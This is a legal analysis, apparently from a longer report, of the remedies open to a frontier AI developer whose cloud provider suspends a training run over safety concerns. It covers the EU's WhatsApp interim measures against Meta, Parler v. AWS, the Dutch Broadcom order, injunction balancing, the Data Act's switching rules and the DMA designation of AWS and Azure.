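According to the Italian competition authority's decision, AGCM (2025), Meta had encouraged chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022 and at first charged for their messages. The Spanish company Elcano, which makes the assistant Luzia, paid about $5,000 a month at first and more than $1 million little more than a year later. In November 2024 Meta made these messages free for all businesses. It added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025.

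On 15 October 2025 Meta banned companies from using WhatsApp's interface mainly to offer an AI assistant. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. Meta decided "in its sole discretion" which companies the ban covered. The ban applied to newcomers at once, while assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave. OpenAI offered to contribute to the cost of the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt some types of message, but Meta agreed to neither proposal.

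Italy's AGCM acted first. Since July, it had been investigating how Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp. On 25 November it extended the investigation to the ban, and on 22 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms immediately. AGCM's *A576* (2025) announced the order two days later. This step took four weeks and ended before the January deadline, so an authority can move quickly when it is already investigating the company.

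The developers had given the AGCM unusually concrete evidence that lost users would not come back. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, monthly users fell by 50 to 60 percent. This time Elcano expected at most half to follow, and possibly none. OpenAI reported that very few of ChatGPT's weekly users on WhatsApp had moved to its app when it urged them to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that assistants would become harder to replace once they remembered what their users cared about.

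The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December (Kirkwood 2026, *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*). Two of the complaints came from small developers: the Californian company behind the assistant Poke and the French startup Agentik (Foo, *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*). In February the Commission told Meta it was considering interim measures. The Commission left Italy out at first because of the AGCM's order, but added it in April.

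Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp on 4 March, but charged a fee. In May it offered them one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission thought the fee was high enough to have the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October, including free access. If Meta disobeys, it faces fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first.

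The order was only the second of its kind since the Regulation took effect in 2004. The first, in 2019, concerned the chip maker Broadcom, though the press release mistakenly dates it to 2009. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), from the same day, gives the correct year. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, added that the Commission would use the power again in similar circumstances.

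### Why the Commission ordered access, and Meta's appeal

The Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. Steptoe explains that the Commission relied on WhatsApp's huge number of users and on network effects, meaning that people stay because their friends are there, which also makes it hard for a new app to enter.

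It then treated the ban as a refusal of access to something Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. Since the Android Auto ruling, a customer refused this kind of access does not have to prove that it is indispensable. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable". That is hard to reconcile with the ruling, or with Steptoe's own point that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given.

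The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected three of Meta's arguments: that the assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored their real access. Elcano had already answered the first argument in Italy, saying that the success of Gemini, Grok and Claude without ever being on WhatsApp proved little about small independent developers with no large platform of their own.

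Meta's technical argument was that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). Ribera said Meta had given no convincing justification for its changes. Elcano saw no inherent difference between chatbot conversations and other business messages, and thought Meta should have tried a less drastic measure than a complete ban. Meta's position was also weak because it kept its own assistant on WhatsApp and had not accepted OpenAI's offer to share the cost. C would have the same problem if it blamed a capacity shortage while giving L's chips to its own researchers.

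*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that European businesses pay for. The order does help OpenAI as well as the startups that complained, but the Commission only restored the terms under which Meta itself had chosen to make these messages free.

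The law firm Slaughter and May, which represents Meta, says Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026. The appeal appears to be still pending, but it does not automatically suspend the order, so Meta would have to request a suspension separately. One company has won such a suspension. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on drug sales, to license its system to competitors. The court suspended the order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order.

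### How far the WhatsApp order applies to computing power

The Commission has found only an apparent infringement, and it may still decide that Meta did nothing wrong. But part of its reasoning fits L well. C would be withdrawing a service it had already provided while keeping its own model on the market, and frontier models improve so quickly that a lost year may be impossible to recover.

L would have more trouble showing that its supplier is dominant, because no supplier of computing power has a position like WhatsApp's. An assistant cut off from WhatsApp can still attract some users through its own app, but L cannot train its model at all without a cluster. A cutoff could therefore hurt L more, though L could also undo the harm completely by renting another cluster.

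Restoring the service could also be harder for C than it was for Meta. Ribera could say that she was only asking Meta to go back to what it had been doing in January. If C had rented L's cluster to another customer, it would have to remove that customer to restore L's service. L therefore needs to ask a court within days to order C to keep the cluster free and L's data intact, even if L argues for resuming the run later.

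Meta also did not claim that the chatbots could cause a catastrophe. If the Commission was wrong about the strain on WhatsApp, the worst likely result was a slower or less reliable messaging service, which Meta could report and the Commission could correct. The Commission might not be able to correct the mistake of ordering C to resume a dangerous run, and the WhatsApp decision gives little indication of how it would handle that risk.

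The Commission made the order six months after opening its investigation. By then, existing assistants outside Italy had faced the ban or the fee for almost five months. A two-week suspension of L's run would end long before the Commission could make such an order. Its power is therefore mainly a threat to suppliers that terminate a contract or prolong a suspension. For a shorter suspension, L would have to go to court.

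### Parler and Amazon Web Services

In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), a US judge took ten days to decide whether AWS, a cloud provider, had to restore service to Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. From November 2020, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account the following night. Parler went offline and sued on 11 January.

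Parler claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a Parler competitor and AWS customer, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. It also claimed that AWS had broken their contract by not giving Parler 30 days to fix the problem, and had unlawfully interfered with Parler's business.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. Parler had almost no evidence of an agreement between AWS and Twitter. It argued that AWS tolerated similar posts on Twitter, but AWS did not host Twitter's feed, so it could not have taken it down. The contract gave a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach, but it also let AWS suspend a customer immediately for breaking the agreement, and terminate at once whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler did not deny that posts on its network broke AWS's rules.

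The judge did not dismiss Parler's fear that it might never recover, but that fear was not enough because its claims were so weak. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host "abusive, violent content". Parler found another host and came back online in February, about five weeks after going offline. In March it dropped the federal case and sued in a state court.

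C would cite this ruling because it involved a cloud provider that cut off a customer to prevent harm to the public. But the judge in Parler's case could read the posts herself, and people had just died at the Capitol, whereas C would be asking a judge to accept a prediction about an unfinished model. AWS also did not run a social network, so Parler had to allege a conspiracy with Twitter to explain why AWS would want to hurt it. L could explain C's motive without alleging a conspiracy.

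Whether L can get an injunction may depend most on its contract with C. AWS won largely because Parler had broken its contract in a way that allowed immediate suspension. If L has kept to its contract and C's terms do not mention dangerous training runs, L could have a good chance of an injunction for breach of contract, without proving anything about market power.

### An order to keep serving for long enough to leave

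A court can also order a supplier to continue its service for a limited time while the customer moves elsewhere. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that looks after motorways, waterways and storm barriers, ran many of its systems on VMware, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to more expensive subscriptions. Rijkswaterstaat decided to leave, but needed technical support and updates until the move was finished.

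In June 2025 the District Court of The Hague ordered Broadcom to provide support to a Dutch government agency for up to two years, with a penalty of €250,000 for each day it failed to do so. The agency did not have to wait for a full trial, because Dutch courts have a fast procedure for urgent cases. The dispute was mainly about what a supplier owes a customer that depends on it, and Broadcom did not claim that the agency's systems were dangerous.

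Such an order would suit L if C had cut it off for commercial reasons. L could finish its run or transfer it in an orderly way, and C would eventually get its cluster back. L would have a weaker claim to two years than an agency responsible for flood defences, but a few months would probably be enough. EU law on switching cloud providers also sets transition periods that do not depend on a judge's discretion.

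But if the danger is real, helping L move the run to another cloud defeats the purpose of the cutoff. A judge who took C's evidence seriously could exclude the run from the exit period and apply it only to everything else L keeps on C's servers, such as its customers' data and the model it already sells.

### Weighing L's loss against an uncertain danger

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a small manufacturer had ended its contract with a large distributor of surgical supplies. The Seventh Circuit upheld an injunction that kept the contract going, and Judge Richard Posner expressed the decision a judge has to make as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

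*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

Here *P* is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Posner did not expect judges to put exact numbers into the formula, but numbers help show why a safety case is so difficult.

Suppose L has a 30 percent chance of winning and would lose $200 million that no later award could repay. L's side of the formula is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million. If C would lose $20 million by serving L, C's side is 0.7 × $20 million, or $14 million. L gets its injunction because its side is larger.

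Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that resuming the run leads to a disaster costing $100 billion. That adds an expected loss of $100 million. The public would bear this loss whether or not C had broken competition law, so there is no reason to multiply it by 0.7. The total against the injunction is then $114 million, and L loses. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the total is $24 million, and L wins again.

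The result depends on a tenfold difference in a probability that nobody can measure, and C supplies the estimate. If a judge accepted C's estimate without evidence, C could defeat any injunction by predicting a larger disaster. A sensible judge would insist on evidence about this particular model and count only the risk that refusing the injunction avoids. If L could restart on another cloud in a week, keeping it off C's cluster would prevent at most one week of danger.

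*Winter* helps C more than this suggests, but only up to a point. Environmental groups had sought limits on the US Navy's sonar exercises because the noise might injure whales. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy, deferring heavily to senior officers' judgement that realistic training was necessary. C could expect no such deference, because it is a private company that profits if L fails, while the officers had no commercial interest in the result. C would do much better if a government body with AI expertise told the court that the danger was credible.

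A judge can also order a company to provide some services but not others. When Epic Games broke Apple's payment rules in August 2020, Apple removed *Fortnite* from the App Store and threatened to cut off the tools Epic needed to maintain Unreal Engine, which many other developers use to build games. Within a week of Epic's request, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers blocked Apple from cutting off the tools but did not order it to restore *Fortnite*. Epic could have brought *Fortnite* back by following the rules it had deliberately broken, whereas the engine's users had no part in the dispute.

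The judge could divide L's case in a similar way. She could order C to keep running L's existing model, so that L still had an income, and to keep the new run's cluster free, but leave that run suspended for perhaps two weeks while an evaluator examined it. She could then decide again with better evidence.

Keeping the cluster empty costs money, and US courts normally require a plaintiff to post security in case the injunction was wrongly granted. At the $100 million a month that L pays in the earlier example, two weeks would come to nearly $50 million. Anthropic could afford that, but a small developer might not be able to, though the judge has discretion to set a lower amount.

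If C still has nothing specific to support its fear after the two weeks, the uncertainty should start to count against C, because L's loss grows every week.

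## The EU Data Act's rules on switching and exit fees

*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Data Act, gives cloud customers in the EU some rights against their providers. These rights do not depend on the provider's market share or on a judge's view of which side would suffer more. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Articles 23 to 31 require providers to let customers leave, and Article 34 covers customers who use several clouds at once.

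In a safety cutoff, Cloud C is trying to stop Developer L's training run, not to keep L as a customer. The switching rules still matter because L may be able to use them to move its half-trained model elsewhere, and perhaps to keep its cluster running during the move.

### Which developers the Act protects

The Act applies to cloud providers "irrespective of their place of establishment" if they serve customers in the Union. The customer's location matters, not the servers'. If the French developer Mistral rented a cluster in Texas, the Texan provider would have to follow the switching rules. The rules don't cover a Californian developer's contract with an American provider, and probably wouldn't even if the cluster were in Sweden.

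An American developer could have its Irish subsidiary sign the contract instead. The Act defines a customer as anyone who has contracted with the provider to use the service, so a subsidiary with its own engineers and work to run would qualify. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a subsidiary that signed for a cluster used only by staff in San Francisco, because it does not explain what makes a customer "in the Union".

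EU competition law does not depend on where the customer is, so Anthropic could in principle complain to the European Commission about SpaceX. But Anthropic presumably has no switching rights under the Data Act for the chips it rents in Memphis.

### How a switch works

The provider must put the customer's switching rights in a written contract. Under Article 25, a switch from C to another cloud takes place as follows:

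1. L sends C a switching notice. The contract can require up to two months' notice.
2. A transition of at most 30 calendar days follows. C must give L reasonable help, keep the data secure and continue the service.
3. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, C has 14 working days from L's request to explain why and propose a longer transition, which may not exceed seven months. L can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
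4. The contract ends when L has successfully switched. L has at least 30 days after the transition to retrieve any remaining data.
5. C then erases L's data.

L can also use the procedure to move to its own data centre, or just to have its data erased.

The data L can take includes what it put into the service and what its use of the service produced. The legislators do not seem to have had AI training in mind, but a saved copy of a partly trained model is output from L's use of the cluster, so L can almost certainly take it. C can hold back its own trade secrets, such as the software it uses to assign jobs to chips.

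If C rents out plain infrastructure, meaning servers and networks without software on top, it must also take reasonable steps to help L get its work running at a basic level on the new provider's equipment, but C does not have to rebuild anything there. A new provider involved in a switch must cooperate in good faith, but the Act does not require it to accept L as a customer or have a cluster available.

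### Exit fees and early termination penalties

A switching charge is a fee for the work the Act requires a provider to do when a customer leaves, including any fee for transferring data out (egress). Providers may charge no more than the switch costs them until 12 January 2027, and from that date they may impose no switching charges.

An early termination penalty is a payment for leaving a fixed-term contract before it ends. The Act's definition of switching charges excludes these penalties, so providers can still demand them after January 2027. Recital 89, in the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "proportionate" penalties that comply with EU or national law. L must also keep paying the ordinary price of the service until the contract ends.

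Article 34 lets providers keep charging for egress, at cost, when a customer uses two clouds in parallel. If L trained its models on another cloud and sold them from C's, C could charge for the data that L regularly transferred between the two. Many frontier developers work this way, so the ban will not remove all their egress fees.

Suppose L stores 10 petabytes with C and pays an illustrative $0.05 per gigabyte to move it. The fee for those 10 million gigabytes is $500,000, and the transfer takes a little over nine days at 100 gigabits a second. L might pay much less, because large customers negotiate their own prices. In early 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft announced that they would waive the fee, on certain conditions, for customers who moved their data to another provider.

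L may not need to move all 10 petabytes before it restarts. Resuming training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) requires about 14 bytes of saved data per parameter, or 14 terabytes in total. Moving that much would cost $700 at the same price and take about 20 minutes. L would also need its training data, but it may already keep a copy elsewhere.

L pays $100 million a month for chips in the earlier example, so the $500,000 egress fee equals less than four hours of rent. If L needs six months to find another cluster, it will wait about 20 times as long for the chips as for the data. L could also owe an early termination penalty. If its contract had two years left and the penalty was a quarter of the remaining rent, L would owe $600 million, though it could dispute whether that was proportionate. Ending switching charges will therefore make little difference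 to a frontier developer, but it could matter a good deal to a smaller company that stores a lot of data and rents few chips.

L would normally owe no early termination penalty if C ended the contract, because L would not be the one ending it early. It is less clear who would pay for the egress. The ban covers charges for switching, and C could argue that a customer it has already dropped is only retrieving its data rather than switching. L would answer that it is still changing from one provider to another, which is how the Act defines a switch.

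### Whether the Act stops a provider from ending service

The switching rules probably do not stop C from ending L's contract. The Act defines switching as a process in which the customer changes from one service to another, and recital 85 calls it "a customer-driven operation". C's duty to continue the service applies during the transition, which cannot start until L asks to switch.

According to recital 9, the Act also leaves national contract law unchanged, including the consequences of ending a contract, unless it provides otherwise. Recital 94 preserves existing rights to terminate. C would cite both recitals, but recital 94 gives C limited support because its two examples are laws on data protection and on digital products sold to consumers, not on suppliers who want to drop a business customer.

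A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces and app stores to give business users 30 days' notice and reasons before ending service to them, with some exceptions. The Data Act's chapter on switching has no such rule.

Article 25(2)(c) requires the contract to provide that it ends when the customer has successfully switched or, if the customer only wants its data erased, when the notice period is over. L might argue that the contract cannot end in any other way. A court is unlikely to agree, because on that reading a cloud contract could never expire and a provider could not drop a customer who had stopped paying.

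If C ends the contract before L has asked to switch, L gets little from these articles. It may not even be able to rely on the 30 days for retrieving data, because that period starts after a transition.

### A switching notice sent before the cutoff

L is in a much better position if it gives notice first. Suppose C's safety staff start asking questions about the run in March. L expects to be cut off and gives notice that it wants to move to another cloud. Once the transition begins, C must "continue the provision of the functions or services under the contract".

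C will stress the last three words. Its contract with L probably lets it suspend a customer who breaks the rules, so C will say it is providing the service on those terms. This argument is good if L has broken a clear rule. It is much weaker if C relies on a clause that lets it end the contract without giving a reason, because a provider could then block any switch by giving notice as soon as a customer asked to leave. A court that took the continuity duty seriously probably would not allow that, although no court appears to have decided the point.

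The switching rules have no exception for danger to the public. The closest is Article 30(6), under which a provider does not have to compromise its own or its customer's "security and integrity of service". As under Article 102, C could rely on it to protect its own network, but not to protect the public from the finished model.

The continuity duty could last for months, because L may extend the transition once for a period it considers "more appropriate for its own purposes", and the Act sets no maximum. If the run had four months left, L could extend the transition by four months and finish the run on C's cluster. C would object that L was using its right to switch providers as a way to stay with C, contrary to the duty of good faith in Article 27. That objection would be fair if L had not looked for another provider, but weak if L had signed with one whose cluster would be ready in four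 months.

Even so, L can easily run out of time. The continuity duty does not clearly apply during the notice period, so C may have up to two months to act under its ordinary terms. C may also give notice first. Suppose C gives L 30 days' notice of termination on 1 June, and L sends a switching notice the same day. If the contract requires two months' notice of a switch, the transition would begin on 1 August, a month after the contract had ended. A customer whose supplier must give 90 days' notice, as SpaceX must under its agreements with Anthropic, would have almost exactly enough time for a two-month notice period and a 30-day transition.

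L also takes a risk by giving notice as a precaution. If the switch succeeds, L's contract ends and L may owe an early termination penalty, although it only wanted to protect its run. The Act has no provision for a customer to withdraw notice.

### A suspended run and the half-trained model

If C only suspends the run, the contract continues and L can still ask to switch. C might keep the chips idle under its suspension clause, but it would eventually have to let L export its data, including the saved copies of the model. An indefinite block on copying the model would therefore be hard to defend under competition law and also under the Data Act, which applies even if C is not dominant.

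If the contract requires two months' notice of a switch, C does not have to start helping L move the model until the two months are over. An evaluator or an authority could use that time to examine the model. This works only if C can validly keep L's access suspended throughout, since a customer with normal access can usually download its files. A supplier worried about dangerous runs could therefore gain more from a long notice period for switching and a clear suspension clause than from a right to delete the customer's data.

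To hold the model back for longer, C would need a government's help. Article 1(6) does not affect member states' powers over public security and their citizens' health and safety, so a national authority with such a power could forbid the transfer. C cannot claim that power for itself, which is consistent with *Hilti*, the nail-gun case.

### Unfair terms in the contract

Article 13 comes closer to limiting C's right to end the contract. It makes certain unfair terms unenforceable when one business has imposed them on another. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the business that imposed it terminate "at unreasonably short notice". Whether the notice is too short depends partly on whether the other business could reasonably switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose. A business may still terminate at short notice if it has "serious grounds".

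In a chip shortage, L could argue convincingly that 30 days' notice is too short for a cluster that takes six months to replace. C would answer that a dangerous run is a serious ground for giving short notice. The Act does not define "serious ground", but specific, documented evidence of danger ought to be enough. This should be easier for C than proving an objective justification under Article 102, because C has to defend only the short notice, not the cutoff's effect on competition.

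L could also challenge a clause that let C alone decide which runs were dangerous. Under Article 13, an imposed term is always unfair if it gives the business that imposed it the exclusive right "to interpret any contractual term". A clause that referred to a published threshold and an outside evaluator would be much safer for C.

However, Article 13 protects fewer developers than this suggests. A term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and could not influence it. A startup that accepts C's standard terms without trying to negotiate does not meet this condition. A frontier developer that spends billions can usually get changes, so it often won't meet the condition either. The protection is most useful to a medium-sized developer that asked for six months' notice and was refused. C would then have to prove that it had not imposed the term.

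It is also doubtful whether Article 13 covers chip rental. It applies to terms about data access and use, and to certain terms about liability and remedies. Recital 60 excludes the parts of a contract unrelated to making data available. C will argue that it rents out computing power and that L's data is incidental. L will reply that C cut it off from its own data by closing the account. Both arguments have some merit, and a court could treat storage and chips separately, in which case L would get its data back but lose the cluster.

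L has a stronger case if C's terms prevent L from retrieving its data. Article 13 presumes that an imposed term is unfair if it prevents a business from getting a copy, during the contract or within a reasonable time afterwards, of data that the business provided or generated. This could help L if C terminates before L has asked to leave, a situation in which the switching rules do not help.

Article 13 applies to contracts signed after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 it will also cover older contracts that have no fixed end, or that were due to run until at least January 2034. If L succeeds, the unfair term no longer applies, but the rest of the contract normally remains. C would then need another ground for the termination. Without one, C would be in breach of contract, and L could ask a court for an urgent order on that basis.

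### The Commission's model clauses

The Act also required the European Commission to recommend standard clauses for cloud contracts before September 2025. The Commission published its *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) two months late and does not seem to have formally adopted it. Companies may use, change or ignore the clauses.

The draft supports C on the main question. It gives the customer the right to send a switching notice, which it describes as "a different instrument from a contract termination notice". It also lets the parties agree to cap how long the customer can extend the transition. C could enter three months as the cap, although L might argue that a cap conflicts with its right under the Act to choose the period itself.

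The draft is useful to L on other points. Its sample notice lets the customer choose a notice period shorter than two months. In the earlier example, L could reply to C's notice of 1 June by asking for a transition starting on 5 June, while the contract was still in force. A court would then have to decide whether C's termination could still take effect at the end of the month, which would be harder to decide than if L had never entered a transition. If a switch fails, the draft also requires both sides to cooperate to complete it and to maintain the service.

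L's reading of Article 13 also has some support. The European Commission mentions unfair terms that make switching cloud providers less viable, and it expects its model terms and clauses to help courts decide what is unfair. This suggests that the Commission thinks Article 13 can be relevant to cloud contracts. But a clause ending the rental of a cluster is not necessarily a term about data.

### Whether a dedicated cluster is covered

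C might try to avoid the switching rules by arguing that it built L's cluster specially. Article 31 makes an exception for services if the provider built most of the main features to meet one customer's specific needs, or developed all the components for that customer. The exception applies only if the provider does not offer the service on a broad commercial scale through its catalogue.

Most training clusters probably fail this test. A cluster of 50,000 Nvidia chips is unusually large, but C may have built it from the same servers, network and software it rents to everyone else. Reserving those machines for L does not make them custom-built. C would have a better case if it had designed a new cooling system, network and control software for L and did not offer them to anyone else.

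The exception would also relieve C of only some of its duties. C would no longer have to help L reach an equivalent level of service elsewhere, and it could charge L for egress even after January 2027 because the limits on switching charges would not apply. But Article 25 would still apply, including the notice period, the transition and the duty to continue the service. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *data processing service* that custom-built services are not fully exempt. C must also tell a prospective customer before signing which obligations will not apply, so mentioning the exception for the first time during a cutoff would be awkward.

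Article 31 fully exempts test versions of a service that a provider offers for a limited time. The cloud service itself has to be the test version. L is paying for a finished cloud service, so C cannot rely on this exemption just because L is still developing its model.

A stronger argument for C is that an entire data centre leased to one developer is not a data processing service. The definition requires "a shared pool" of computing resources that customers can quickly obtain and release with little effort from the provider. Recital 80 describes a pool as shared when several users have access to the service, even though their work runs separately. An ordinary cloud service fits this definition easily, but Colossus 1 fits it badly because Anthropic took all its capacity under agreements that run for years.

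L would reply that the definition covers infrastructure services in general and that C should not be able to escape the Act by renting out more chips at once. This argument is persuasive when L's cluster is part of a commercial cloud and C could rent the same machines to somebody else next month, but less so when L is the only tenant in a building. If a court accepted C's argument, L would lose all its switching rights, not just the few that Article 31 removes, so the developers with the largest training runs may have the least protection.

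### Proposed changes

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), the amendments would exempt some providers from most of the switching rules, but only for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. One exemption would cover services that providers have largely adapted to a customer's needs, and the other would cover small and medium-sized providers and some slightly larger companies. Contract terms that conflict with the phasing out of switching charges would still be void.

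The exemption for adapted services would help providers of training clusters little, because it does not cover infrastructure, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The other exemption is for smaller companies, and the large cloud providers and CoreWeave are too big to qualify.

The June 2026 compromise text from the Council of the European Union, where the member states negotiate, would expressly permit proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, lists this among the most significant changes. The change would make little difference to L, since the Act already allows such penalties, but it would remove an argument that they are disguised switching charges.

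Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete both exemptions. They fear that providers would relabel standard services as custom-made to keep customers locked in. The Council of the European Union agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). But Simmons & Simmons cite a letter in which European industry groups said they did not expect Parliament's position before early 2027. The ban on switching charges should therefore take effect in January, before any amendment does. None of the changes to the switching rules that the firm describes would restrict a provider from ending service.

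### Who enforces the Act

Each member state chooses the authority that enforces the Act and sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". For several other chapters, the Act allows fines up to the maximum in the EU's data protection law. It sets no such maximum for the switching rules, so the penalties C could face depend on which country's authority is responsible for C.

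Germany's law for enforcing the Data Act came into force on 30 May 2026 and gave that task to the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. A developer in Berlin can complain there, but another country's authority may decide the case, because a provider comes under the member state where it has its main EU establishment. That is probably Luxembourg for AWS and Ireland for Microsoft and Google. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state, and until it does, every member state can act against it.

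The Act gives authorities no fixed deadline for deciding complaints, so L would probably prefer to go to court. Business customers seem able to sue providers in at least some cases, although the law firm Kennedys writes that they have no direct right of action. Article 38 gives customers a right to complain to an authority "without prejudice to any other administrative or judicial remedy". Article 25 also requires the provider to put the switching rights in the contract, and a customer can normally sue for breach of contract. L would find it harder to sue if C had left the clauses out, because national law would then determine whether a court could treat them as part of the contract anyway.

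With the clauses in its contract, L could use a fast national procedure, as Rijkswaterstaat did against Broadcom, and point to a transition period C had accepted in writing.

### What easier exit does to a cutoff

The switching rules weaken C's bargaining position before any cutoff. Suppose C tells L that it must let an outside evaluator test the model or lose its cluster. If leaving meant paying a large fee or abandoning its data, L might well agree to the test. Under the Data Act, L can instead give notice, take its model and continue with a provider that imposes fewer conditions, as long as it can find one with enough chips. C would then have neither stopped the run nor learned what the model can do. L would find the condition harder to avoid if C's competitors each independently decided to impose it too.

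The same rules make it harder for L to claim that it was locked in. In the United States, Subspace's claim about a market limited to AWS failed partly because it had not adequately alleged that customers were unable to estimate their costs in advance. The Data Act requires providers to publish information about early termination penalties and about services that are very complex or costly to leave. A European customer who had that information before signing would struggle to claim that the cost was a surprise. C could also cite these disclosures to argue that its customers make an informed choice at the outset, which is one of the Commission's four conditions on locked-in customers.

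C could also tell a judge that L does not need an urgent order because L is free to move its data elsewhere. L's best answer is that it can move its data in nine days but cannot find another cluster for six months. L should therefore base its case on the shortage of large clusters, supported by written refusals from other cloud providers, rather than on fees or file formats.

C can use these arguments only if L can actually leave with its data. If C stops the run but promptly hands over the model, L's remaining problem is a shortage that C may not have caused. But if C keeps the model, L cannot continue the run even if another cloud has a cluster ready.

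## Gatekeeper rules for AWS and Azure, and the United Kingdom's cloud inquiry

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their clouds, AWS and Azure. AWS and Azure are the first cloud services to come under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on very large digital platforms. Most of the relevant duties protect customers who want to leave and put few limits on a provider that wants to drop a customer, so they help Developer L less than the word "gatekeeper" suggests.

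### Why AWS and Azure are gatekeepers

Companies usually become gatekeepers by meeting size thresholds. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists these as either annual turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, plus a service with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud providers mostly sell to organisations under contract, so their individual users are hard to count, and neither AWS nor Azure met the thresholds.

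The Commission can also designate a service after investigating qualitative factors such as lock-in, switching costs and vertical integration. It opened investigations of AWS and Azure in November 2025. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it concluded that AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. It also found that customers depend heavily on them, that proprietary technical features make switching difficult, and that large investments in AI reinforce their position. In its earlier preliminary findings, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission went further and called the companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

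L could quote these findings in a competition case, although designation does not prove dominance. The findings would help most if L depended on a proprietary feature such as Amazon's Trainium chips, and much less if L rented Nvidia chips and was unable to leave solely because every other large cluster was full.

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. After that, the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a breach. The first fines under the DMA, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, both far below that limit.

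### Objections to the designation

Amazon will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power, according to Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that Amazon lawyer Andrew DeVore warned that the designation could deter investment in infrastructure. An appeal would not automatically suspend the duties. In 2024, the General Court refused a request from ByteDance, which owned TikTok, to suspend its own designation, and it rejected the company's full challenge five months later.

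Business groups dispute the idea of a cloud gatekeeper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that companies do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers, and that the Commission should use Article 102 if it has evidence of harm. The Chamber is right that AWS differs from an app store, because a bank's customers do not find the bank through AWS. But the bank still needs AWS to reach its customers, because its app may go offline if AWS stops serving it. Under Article 102, L would also face the problem of proving dominance again.

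Microsoft's complaint about Google is reasonable, at least for AI developers. Google rents chips to developers that compete with its Gemini models, and its cloud is growing faster than AWS. The campaign group Open Markets Institute Europe, which supports the designations, also wants the Commission to investigate Google Cloud (*OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*). For now, a developer that rents from Google, SpaceX or CoreWeave has none of the rights described below.

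### No need to prove dominance or harm

If Cloud C is AWS or Azure, L has to prove only that C broke one of the duties listed in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), rather than dominance and exclusion, as Article 102 would require. C cannot defend itself by proving that competition survived or that its conduct had benefits that outweighed its harms. According to its preamble, the Act aims to keep markets open and fair, whatever effect a particular gatekeeper's conduct has on competition.

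L would also have an easier test to meet if it needed an urgent order. Under Article 24 of the DMA, the Commission can impose interim measures to prevent serious and irreparable damage to a gatekeeper's users, not just to competition. The collapse of L's business could therefore count. The Commission would first have to open proceedings against C and find an apparent breach.

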